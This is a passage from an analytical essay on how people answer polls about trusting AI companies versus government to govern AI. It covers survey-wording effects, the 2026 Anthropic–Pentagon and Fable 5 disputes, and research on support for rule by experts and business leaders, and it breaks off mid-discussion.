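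The two questions also differ because using AI responsibly is a matter of conduct, while deciding how it is developed is a matter of authority. Someone asked about the federal government may picture surveillance or military drones in the first case and safety inspectors in the second. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens, 58% trusted themselves "a great deal" to use technology responsibly, twice the share who said the same of healthcare providers, but that does not imply that most Americans want personal charge of technology policy.

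Net trust was higher when a poll named companies individually. Across ten leading AI brands, Morning Consult found that an average of 25% of adults trusted each one to do the right thing, 17% distrusted it and 58% had no opinion. The average brand had positive net trust, while "AI companies" had −14 the same spring. Some of the difference must come from the wording about responsible AI use. But people may also think of a product they find useful, such as Gemini, when a pollster names it, and of layoffs and deepfakes when asked about "AI companies".

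Polls also find less distrust when people do not have to rate anyone. Morning Consult gave respondents lists of statements about American AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. When Quinnipiac asked people to rate similar leaders, 74% gave a poor rating. Much of the distrust that polls record may be real but mild, an opinion people give when asked but do not otherwise think about.

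The public relations firm Edelman asked people whom they trusted to tell the truth about AI. Fortune (2025) reported that respondents trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or a government leader. Executives and politicians therefore did about equally badly on honesty. In other polls, which of the two is trusted more depends on what people are asked to trust them to do, so a headline that omits this is of little use.

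### Age, party and use of AI

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans do but have less trust in the companies that make it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults that summer, 15% of those under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Morning Consult's average net trust in AI brands was about 4 among Generation Z, 18 among millennials and 9 among baby boomers. Older people are warier of AI itself, and nearly half of those aged 65 and over told Morning Consult that they do not trust it at all.

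Trust has also fallen quickly among young adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. The questions were about businesses in general, so respondents could have been thinking of AI developers such as OpenAI or of employers that use AI to screen job applications.

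Republicans trust the industry more than Democrats do, and the gap is new. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026, Axios reported, it was 12 points higher. Morning Consult traces much of the recent change to Democrats, whose net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to about 7 in April 2026, while the Republican figure stayed near 18. The timing suggests that some people judge AI companies by the politicians those companies seem close to. If so, a change of president could reverse the gap even if no company changed its behavior. However, Gallup found that Republican trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

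Most Republicans want the government to play a role in AI, despite their greater trust in the companies. In Anthropic's survey, 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 79% of Democrats. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

Trust also differs sharply by income. In Morning Consult's poll, adults earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 on responsible use of AI, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. People who expect to gain from AI may trust the companies selling it more readily, but the poll did not test that explanation.

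The heaviest users are a good test of whether people who are satisfied with AI products also accept private control of AI. Anthropic looked separately at the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home (2,717 respondents). They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, and were much less inclined to want development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of everyone. In Annenberg's survey, people who used AI many times a month or almost daily were less likely than non-users to think the government had done too little (63% compared with 71%). The sample included only 253 non-users, so this difference could be chance.

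Heavy AI users seem to want about as much government involvement as other people. If people granted companies the right to decide in return for good products, heavy users should want noticeably less. This loosely fits Abiri's prediction that good performance will not make up for the lack of a recognised public author. The fit is only loose because people can support "government involvement" while wanting very little of it. Someone can favour a law on children's safety, for example, and be happy for Anthropic to decide everything else. When Anthropic asked about eight specific areas, a majority supported more than a minimal government role only in privacy and child safety.

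Heavy users are also more often young, male, urban, employed and university-educated, and many like to try new technology before others do, so their trust may have come before their use. Among Americans overall, Morning Consult found that the share using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while trust in AI brands had been falling since October 2025.

### Trusting the chatbot but not its maker

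The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, has found a similar split in other countries. Its *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds of online consultation in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 55% trust AI chatbots but about 34% trust AI companies, and that 37% think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

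*More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in a round with 1,052 participants, 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted their elected officials. The project misdescribes this result when it claims that 58% of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives. Participants answered a separate question about each, so the figures imply that at least 30% trusted a chatbot and did not trust officials, but not that 58% trusted the chatbot more. Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* pools three rounds and puts trust in chatbots lower, at 50%.

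The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies is partly due to how the questions were worded. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants said how far they trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests" and how far they trusted AI companies "to do what is right". A user who thinks that ChatGPT gives good advice about a rash, but that OpenAI has wronged the writers whose books it used for training, could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

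Participants also distrust AI companies much less than Americans do in Quinnipiac's poll. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 34.6% trust the companies and 36.9% distrust them, so the companies do slightly better than elected officials. Participants still distrust the companies more than their chatbots, which only 15.5% distrust.

The participants were probably keener on AI than most people. Two-thirds of them used it for emotional support at least once a month, whereas in Quinnipiac's American poll in March, 15% had ever used AI for personal advice and 5% for companionship. Habits may well differ in other countries, but the gap is very large. A round of about 1,000 people across some 70 countries also averages only about 15 people per country, far too few to describe opinion in any one of them.

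Even if the split is smaller than the project suggests, people who trust Claude but not Anthropic are still relying on a company they distrust, whether or not they think about it. If they think about it, they could come to trust Claude less, or their good experiences with it could improve their view of the company. The project's surveys cannot show which is more likely.

Morning Consult's polling on ChatGPT in 28 countries provides better evidence on individual countries. Net trust in ChatGPT was about 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, it rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Morning Consult published a comparison, all except the United States, Canada and Australia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large international surveys, likewise finds people in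 Southeast Asia the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, and people in North America and Europe more sceptical. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the field, concentrates on the more sceptical countries, particularly the United States and Britain. American distrust of AI companies may be a poor guide to opinion in countries such as Nigeria and India.

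### General distrust and the missing trend

Some of the distrust has little to do with AI, because Americans distrust most large institutions. In Anthropic's survey, only independent experts scored much above 20%. But general cynicism cannot explain why AI companies came last in that survey, or why technology leaders came last in Pew's. Some of the distrust is therefore specific to the industry, though AI companies trailed state and local government by only four points in Anthropic's survey.

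People can also distrust an institution and still believe it should be in charge. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll*, only 19% of Americans under 30 trusted the federal government to do the right thing most or all of the time. In the CNBC poll of people aged 18 to 34, 40% said that the federal government must set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. At least some young people seem to want a government they do not trust to set the rules. Low trust in AI companies therefore does not by itself show that people think the companies have no right to decide.

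Of the 198 product categories that Morning Consult tracks, AI has the tenth-highest level of distrust among people who know the brands, at 25.5%. Tobacco ranks first at 32.2%, and hard seltzer, a fizzy alcoholic drink, is just above AI at 25.8%. Few people who distrust hard seltzer brands would say that the makers have no right to choose the flavours, so people can distrust a brand without disputing its maker's right to make decisions. AI companies may differ because their decisions reach further, but a brand-trust score does not measure that.

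It is hard to say whether Americans are losing trust in AI companies over the long run, because pollsters have rarely repeated the same question. Gallup's question is one of the few that go back to 2023, and the answers show no steady decline. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Morning Consult's tracking of AI brands also shows a rise followed by a fall, from a peak of about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. Both series end before the AI security incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly but has published only the first wave, so there is no second result yet to compare with its 15%.

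## Polls that make people choose between companies and government

Someone who distrusts OpenAI may distrust Congress even more, so low trust in AI companies does not show whom people would rather have in charge. Forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between stated options, are better evidence of that preference. But respondents can only pick options the pollster included, so the list of options can affect the results as much as the public's opinions do.

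### Partnerships, experts and "none of the above"

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel belonging to the research non-profit RAND. It first asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. Of the respondents, 48% gave the top score of 10 and 78% gave at least 6.

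They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Of the people who chose something else, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

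Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people with no opinion. That is probably right for many of them, but people who considered the whole list and trusted nobody on it would also choose it. The list had no "don't know" option, so both groups gave the same answer. Others may have wanted an institution that wasn't listed. For example, independent experts were by far the most trusted group in Anthropic's survey, but RAND's respondents could not choose them.

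The question was also about running AI systems, although the paper presents the answers as views on oversight. Airlines operate aircraft and a public agency certifies them, and few passengers would want the agency to operate them too. Someone who wanted the same arrangement for AI, with OpenAI running its models and a federal inspector approving them, might well have chosen "public-private partnership" as the closest option.

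The people who care most about oversight are the least inclined to choose companies. Sargent and colleagues modelled the odds of choosing each answer over "none of the above", holding age, sex, income and views about American and Chinese leadership in AI constant. For each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23% (the coefficient is 0.208, and e^0.208 ≈ 1.23). The odds rose by about 12% for the US government and fell by about 9% for private firms. Over five points on the scale, the odds almost triple for a multinational partnership and fall by nearly two-fifths for private firms. Men chose private firms more often than women did, and every older generation chose them more often than Generation Z.

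Multinational partnerships may be popular partly because respondents weren't told of any drawbacks. In the same survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and a multinational body could well hinder that leadership. The non-profit Fathom polled Americans on slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83% supported a slowdown until people understand the risks better. Respondents were almost evenly split on international coordination to manage it, and support fell further when they were told that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions.

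Respondents to other surveys with long lists of options also rank companies below other bodies without excluding them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked American adults who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices for both, and the technology companies building the systems came fourth. Respondents to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) survey of 1,601 adults in California wanted industry to help write safety guidelines alongside government, universities and civil society, and wanted the government to require companies to test their most advanced systems. Many people seem willing to let companies help write rules that someone else enforces.

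### Company-led or government-led standards

The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between standards led by companies and standards led by the federal government, without offering partnerships or scientists as options (*AI Toplines*, 2026). In the poll, conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026, 62% chose the government, 24% chose the companies and 14% were not sure. Majorities of Democrats (67% to 23%), Republicans (61% to 25%) and independents (57% to 25%) chose the government.

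Respondents first read one argument that companies understand the technology best and another that the risks could affect the public and national security. The two answer options were less balanced than these arguments. One let companies write their own standards and judge whether they were meeting them, while the other had the government set "clear" standards and do the judging. A voter who would let engineers at Google DeepMind write a technical standard, provided that someone else checked the results, had no option that matched this view and probably chose the government.

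The question also came after five others about reviewing AI models, two of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. That may have raised the government's share, but 38 points is a large lead for question order to produce. In related questions, voters also preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and a formal review before release to relying mostly on companies' own tests by 68% to 20%.

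Self-regulation was more popular than no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safeguards, only 8% of voters chose no regulation, a third of the share who chose company-led standards. Some voters apparently think companies can hold themselves to rules. Voters also preferred mandatory safeguards to a stricter option, a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight questions about federal oversight and finds support ranging from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for letting government experts test models before release, in a question that mentioned critics' fears of too much government influence over private companies. A majority supported oversight in every question, but its size depended on what else respondents had just read. GovAI's review of the field cautions that this is true of AI surveys in general.

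### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave pollsters a real company and government department to ask about. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models by Friday, February 27, or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic still refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. A day before the deadline, its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). According to Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, Anthropic was rejecting an offer the Pentagon had called its "best and final".

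President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. By early March the supply-chain-risk designation was formal, and Anthropic had sued.

eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* summarises the administration's position as being that a private company's rules should not constrain military policy. This argument should carry weight with anyone persuaded by the case against private authority over AI, because Hegseth answers to an elected president and Amodei does not. An opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, adds that the Pentagon wanted Claude only for "all lawful purposes". The government itself held that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, so on paper this limit already excluded it. Anthropic's supporters could reply that a contract protects the company even if the government later changes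 its reading of the law, and that Anthropic was only declining to supply a service the Pentagon could buy elsewhere.

Most Americans took Anthropic's side when pollsters put the question in general terms. Two days before the deadline, Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank in Washington. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% said private technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. Respondents could agree with this and still think the government should make the final decision.

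ITIF's other question dealt more directly with who has authority, and support was lower. Respondents chose between allowing AI companies to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and requiring them to give the military full access. They favored allowing the restrictions by 53% to 29%. Among Democrats, 58% would allow the restrictions, compared with 43% of Republicans.

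Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about the dispute, and 56% had heard little or nothing. Asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 22% named an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% AI companies and 14% the military. Yet 53% would let AI companies restrict military use, so many people seem to have accepted a company's right to refuse without particularly trusting its judgement.

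Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a poll of 1,541 registered voters conducted from March 8 to 12. On a general question about a company that does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes, 42% said the company should have the right to decide, 23% wanted the two sides to work out a compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. One Republican who sided with the military compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids customers to eat with their right hand.

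When Change Research described the actual dispute and named Hegseth, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with him. Democrats backed the company by 78% to 4% and independents by 60% to 17%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The pollster wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but the Republican figures seem inconsistent with that.

Compromise did even better in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted among 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Morning Consult asked what the government should do if an AI company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The most popular answer, at 41%, was to negotiate limits or safeguards. Another 12% would require the company to allow those uses, 16% would ban it from doing business in the United States, and 31% were not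 sure. The answer choices did not include simply accepting the refusal, so some of the 41% may have preferred that.

One poll found more support for the government than for Anthropic. In March, the marketing agency Team Lewis asked 1,000 Americans about labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Robbins (2026) reports that 48% approved, 24% disapproved and 28% were unsure. Yet 61% of respondents wanted AI companies to have a "major" or "limited" say over how the military uses AI, and only 24% wanted the government to decide alone. A "limited say" could mean anything from a veto to non-binding advice, so the 61% is weak evidence of support for Anthropic's position. But it suggests that many people who approved of the label did not want the company excluded from these decisions.

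### The shutdown of Fable 5

In June the positions were reversed, and the government wanted to restrict a model that Anthropic wanted to keep selling. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

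According to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, Amazon and other technology firms had raised security concerns with the White House. At 1:15 p.m. on June 12, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. The export controls followed at 5:21 p.m. David Sacks, until recently the president's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amodei had refused to fix it. A person briefed on the conversations disputed this and said that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns.

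Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a demonstration of the technique that turned up a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said that this order met none of those standards.

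The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards.

Verasight ran its June survey on the 18th and 19th, while the models were still offline. It found that 49% thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, 15% thought the companies should, and 35% were not sure. A later summary, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), puts the companies at 16%, presumably because of rounding. The option favouring companies included a reason, that they understand the technology better than regulators, while the option favouring government included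 none, so any effect of the wording probably helped the companies.

People were less sure about this specific case. When asked who could better determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% trusted the government, 14% trusted Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The widely reported finding that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic therefore reflects only the 44% who chose one or the other.

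A more leading question produced a much larger majority for the government. In the same survey, 81% supported letting federal authorities stop a company from releasing an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". That phrase assumes someone has already established the risk, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies propose for their own industry. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established firms and blocking competitors. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were not sure. Suspicion was strongest among people under 30, at 53%. Like Reason, many Americans evidently suspect self-interest when Amodei or Altman asks for regulation.

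### Why the company won in March and lost in June

The main results of the polls on the two disputes are these.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Choice | Company's side | Government's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | February 25 | Let companies restrict uses, or require full military access | 53% | 29% |
| Change Research | March 8–12 | Company decides, or military may use any technology | 42% | 17% |
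| Change Research | March 8–12 | Anthropic or Hegseth | 47% | 31% |
| Robbins | March | Disapprove or approve of the supply-chain-risk label | 24% | 48% |
| Verasight | June 18–19 | Final say in safety disputes | 15% | 49% |
| Verasight | June 18–19 | Trust to determine whether the model is safe | 14% | 30% |

Companies led the government by 24 points on ITIF's question but trailed it by 34 on Verasight's question about who should have the final say. Public opinion probably did not shift that much in the four months between the two polls; they asked different questions about different disputes. Government-led standards were already 38 points ahead in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which ended the day before the government acted against Fable 5.

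Party loyalty explains some of the answers but not the difference between the March and June results. It strongly affected the choice between Anthropic and Hegseth. In a small experiment in Verasight's survey, naming Senator Bernie Sanders as the sponsor of a public-ownership bill also cut Republican support from 59% to 48%. But the Trump administration was Anthropic's opponent both times, so Democrats who backed the company in March to oppose the administration had the same reason to back it in June. Instead, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats wanted the government to have the final say, almost the same as the 52% of Republicans. Republicans mostly sided with the government in both cases, so Democrats account for much of the apparent change.

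Party loyalty seems to explain some of the preference for government, but it cannot explain all of it. Democrats who were asked who should "generally" decide may have been picturing a future administration. When the question was about Anthropic in particular, Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, a wider margin than in the population as a whole. But even on that question, more Democrats trusted the government than trusted Anthropic.

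People worry about AI surveillance and weapons, perhaps enough to support anyone who resists them. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, about 60% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it, and 73% wanted a human to approve any use of lethal force by an AI-powered system. Support for a company's refusal also depends on what the AI would be used for. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a poll of 1,251 likely voters, of whom 53% said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations and 66% said the same about analysing citizens' personal data.

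Still, companies did well even when a question didn't mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. Change Research's general question referred only to "certain purposes", and among people who chose one side outright, 71% chose the company (42 out of 59). In ITIF's question, which mentioned both uses, 65% of such people did (53 out of 82). The polls differ in other ways, and any mention of the military may make people think of weapons. But if fear of these two uses fully explained the support for companies, the question that mentioned them should have produced the larger share.

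Wording is a more serious alternative explanation. ITIF reports that 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security, an 18-point lead for the company's side. When Team Lewis asked about approving a supply-chain-risk label, the company's side trailed by 24 points. The results differ by 42 points, though the polls were taken within weeks of each other and concerned much the same government action. "Penalising" suggests punishment, while "supply-chain risk" sounds like an audit finding. In ITIF's poll, 30% were unsure what to think about such designations, and wording easily sways people who are unsure.

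Sponsors also choose what to ask. Americans for Responsible Innovation had taken a side before its poll came out, when its president, Brad Carson, signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, according to *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026). Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance. A sponsor hoping for a different result might have asked whether a contractor should be able to overrule the armed forces in wartime, though the sponsors' positions don't make the answers false.

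Wording alone probably doesn't explain the contrast, however, because the polls on each dispute mostly agree. ITIF and Change Research worded their questions quite differently, and both found more support for the company. The AI Policy Institute and Verasight also used different wording, and both found more support for the government on safety. Only the Team Lewis result clearly differs from the others.

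A simpler explanation is that people side with whoever wants the stricter limit. This fits both results, because Anthropic wanted more restrictions than the government in March and fewer in June. It also fits the preference for required reviews over voluntary ones. But it can't be a general rule. Voters preferred safeguards to a ban on more powerful AI, and the most popular position on AI-controlled weapons in ITIF's poll (49%) was to research them without deploying them. Verasight's question about the final say also did not specify which side wanted the stricter rule, although many respondents may have assumed it was the government.

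The difference might instead lie in what the company was claiming a right to do. In March Anthropic claimed a right to refuse a customer, while in June it wanted to go on selling a product that the government considered unsafe. People who see these as different kinds of claim would support a company's refusal even if they had no great trust in its judgement, but would want someone else to decide whether its products are safe. Respondents answered this way, and their answers also match the distinction between decisions that a company makes about its own business and decisions that impose a risk on everyone else.

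This last explanation fits the evidence best, since it accounts for the Democrats' answers, the responses to Change Research's general question and the low trust in companies in both disputes. But a company that refuses a customer usually also wants the stricter limit. The two explanations therefore predict the same results in both disputes, and these polls cannot distinguish between them.

### A survey that could separate the explanations

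A pollster could invent short disputes between an AI company and the federal government and vary four details at random:

- whether the company or the government wants the stricter limit;
- whether they disagree about supplying a government agency or about releasing a model to the public;
- whether the model would analyse citizens' private messages or do something less alarming, such as design batteries;
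- whether the president is a Republican or a Democrat.

Every respondent would then choose from the same answers: the company decides, the government decides, an independent body decides, the two sides must agree, or not sure. A separate question would ask whom they expect to make the better decision, so that trust and perceived legitimacy do not get mixed up again.

Four details with two versions each make 16 disputes. With 3,200 respondents, 200 people would read each dispute, and a pollster would measure the effect of any single detail by comparing 1,600 people with the other 1,600. The margin of error for that comparison is about 3.5 points. It doubles to about 7 points for testing whether one detail changes the effect of another, such as whether party matters more when the subject is surveillance. A pollster interested in such combinations would need a larger sample.

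The polls on both disputes are American. People in India or Britain would have been judging a foreign government, but a pollster could repeat the experiment in other countries using the local government and an invented company.

The most informative version would describe a government that wants a powerful model released quickly, perhaps to keep ahead of China, and a company that thinks the model is too dangerous to release. People should back the company if they side with whoever wants the stricter limit, or if they care about a firm's right to withhold its own product. To separate those two motives, the pollster would need a dispute in which the company is willing to supply a government agency under certain conditions and the government wants to forbid the sale altogether. People who want the stricter limit would then back the government, and people who think a company may choose its own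 customers would back the company. If support instead followed the president's party in every version, the apparent agreement between Democrats and Republicans in June would have resulted from how the question was worded.

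## Research on public support for rule by experts and business leaders

Americans trust independent experts with decisions about AI far more than they trust companies or governments. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts. Political scientists were studying the appeal of unelected decision-makers long before pollsters asked about AI. Their surveys were about who should run a country, and some found support for business people as well as experts. If that support extended to AI, founders such as Altman and Amodei might have more public backing than the trust polls suggest.

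### The stealth democracy thesis

*Stealth Democracy* (Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, 2002), the best-known argument of this kind, draws on American focus groups and a national survey from the late spring of 1998. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse conclude that most people dislike politics, have strong views on few issues and would rather leave the decisions to someone else. In their account, people still want democratic institutions to exist, but out of sight, like a stealth bomber that radar does not detect. People also want to be able to hold officials accountable on the rare occasions when they care enough to do so.

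*The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) reports how many respondents agreed with the survey's main statements, which are shortened below.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Elected officials should stop talking and take action on important problems | 86% |
| What people call compromise is really selling out one's principles | 60% |
| Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions | Nearly a third |
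| Government would run better if non-elected, independent experts made the decisions, not politicians or the people | Nearly a third |

According to Theiss-Morse, people in a democracy support rule by experts and business leaders partly because they think everyone already agrees. In the same survey, 80% of respondents believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, yet the most common answer, crime, came from only 6.5%. To someone who thinks the whole country shares the same goals, debate looks like bickering and government looks like a management job, so an expert or a good manager would seem the obvious person to do it.

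Nearly half of the respondents agreed with at least one of the statements about business people and experts. If just under a third agreed with each, only about a sixth can have agreed with both (⅓ + ⅓ − ½ = ⅙). So the two groups were already partly separate in 1998. Roughly half of those who would have handed decisions to business people did not want experts to have them, and vice versa.

Some estimates of the number of "stealth democrats" are higher. Muhlberger (2018), in *Stealth Democracy*, cites the book as finding that 93.5% of respondents agreed with at least one of three stealth statements and 76% with at least two. But much of these totals comes from the 86% who endorsed the complaint about talkative politicians, and someone can be impatient with Congress without wanting to replace it.

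Respondents did not want to abolish elected politicians either. In *Attitudes toward Specific Processes*, a chapter of the book, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse report that people placed their ideal system about midway between direct democracy and decisions by elected officials. That scale did not include decisions by neutral experts, which is one reason the book goes on to other questions. In *Americans' Desire for Stealth Democracy*, the chapter that sets out the full thesis, they acknowledge taking "some interpretational liberties" with the results.

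### Advising and deciding

It is easy to agree with a one-line statement that experts would do a better job. *Stealth Democracy Revisited* (VanderMolen, 2017) asked Americans more precise questions, which set expert decision-making in a contemporary context, as part of a large academic election survey in 2014. The answers confirmed that people are not strongly attached to the usual forms of democratic participation, but their preference for experts weakened and seemed shallow. Many who agreed with the original statement may have been complaining about politicians more than proposing that experts replace them.

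Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, approached the problem by writing an opposite for each of the four statements. One said that the people and their elected representatives, not unelected experts, should have the final say. Another said that running a government differs in important ways from managing a business. They included both sets in a 2006 survey of more than 3,000 Americans.

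Respondents also agreed at very high rates with the opposite, democratic statements, which someone who truly wanted experts and business people in charge should have rejected. Their scores on the two sets were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07, where −1 would mean that the two sets of answers ran exactly opposite to each other and 0 that there was no relationship. Only 4% accepted all eight statements, so people were not simply agreeing with everything.

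Neblo and colleagues explain the result by saying that the democratic statements capture how people believe government should work, while the stealth statements capture what they would accept as an improvement on a system they consider corrupt. If this is correct, a person can welcome expert rule without thinking that experts have any right to rule. The same could be true of someone who accepts AI companies making decisions about AI because Congress has not made them.

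Other surveys blur the line between using experts and obeying them. Rojon, Pilet and colleagues (2023), in *Which political outsiders do Europeans prefer as ministers?*, measured people's demand for expertise with four statements:

- leaders should have more education and skill than ordinary citizens;
- scientific evidence, not ideology, should guide how society deals with its problems;
- the country's problems require experts to solve them;
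- the country would be better off if independent experts made the important decisions.

Only the last of these statements would take power away from elected politicians. A voter who wants the health minister to listen to epidemiologists but still make the decision could agree with all the others. A high score therefore shows a wish for competent government, which is much more common than a wish for government by scientists.

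### Who holds technocratic attitudes

Researchers in Europe have studied the same preference as support for technocracy, or government by people chosen for their expertise instead of by election. In *Technocratic attitudes*, Bertsou and Pastorella (2016) combined surveys of individual Europeans with information about their countries' institutions. Support for expert decision-making depended on how much people trusted their parliaments and other representative institutions, and on what they thought of democracy itself. Past authoritarian rule by a party also helped explain why support was higher in some countries than in others.

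In *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen*, Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam (2026) studied who holds technocratic views. In December 2020, they surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine democracies: France, Germany, Britain, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia and the United States. They treat a technocratic outlook as a combination of three beliefs: that expertise can identify the best policy, that a more capable elite should guide society, and that party politics damages the common good. They then used a statistical method to group respondents who gave similar answers.

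Members of the technocratic group were more educated than others. They trusted political institutions less than supporters of ordinary party democracy did, but more than populists did. They were also further left on economic questions than mainstream voters. Bertsou and colleagues had expected them to favour free markets, reasoning that people who doubt politicians' competence would rather leave a complex economy to the market. People who favour redistribution and public services seem unlikely to want shareholders to control a powerful technology, although the survey had no question about this.

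Populists also wanted expertise in politics, but unlike the technocratic group, they rejected rule by an elite. This bears on the argument that AI companies should decide because they understand the technology best. Many people, including many populists, would agree that knowledge is important, but far fewer may agree that it entitles those who have it to decide for everyone else.

The survey's timing may have affected the results. In December 2020 the pandemic had put scientists on television every night, so people may have been thinking of doctors when they answered questions about experts. They might have answered differently about engineers at a software company.

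### Scientists compared with business leaders

Researchers who ask about particular professions find that scientists and business leaders appeal to different people. Rojon and colleagues summarise two American studies. In VanderMolen's, people most favoured government by fellow citizens or independent experts, followed by elected politicians, and least favoured government by business people or bureaucrats. The other, a 2021 study by Hibbing and others, found that wanting to empower scientists, doctors and independent experts is a different attitude from wanting to empower business people, generals and religious leaders.

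Rojon and colleagues surveyed around 24,000 people in 15 European countries in the winter of 2021–22. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how they would feel about a university professor, a senior civil servant, a business executive, a member of parliament and a former minister joining the government. The researchers counted someone as preferring an outsider if they rated that outsider at least one point above their average rating for the two politicians.

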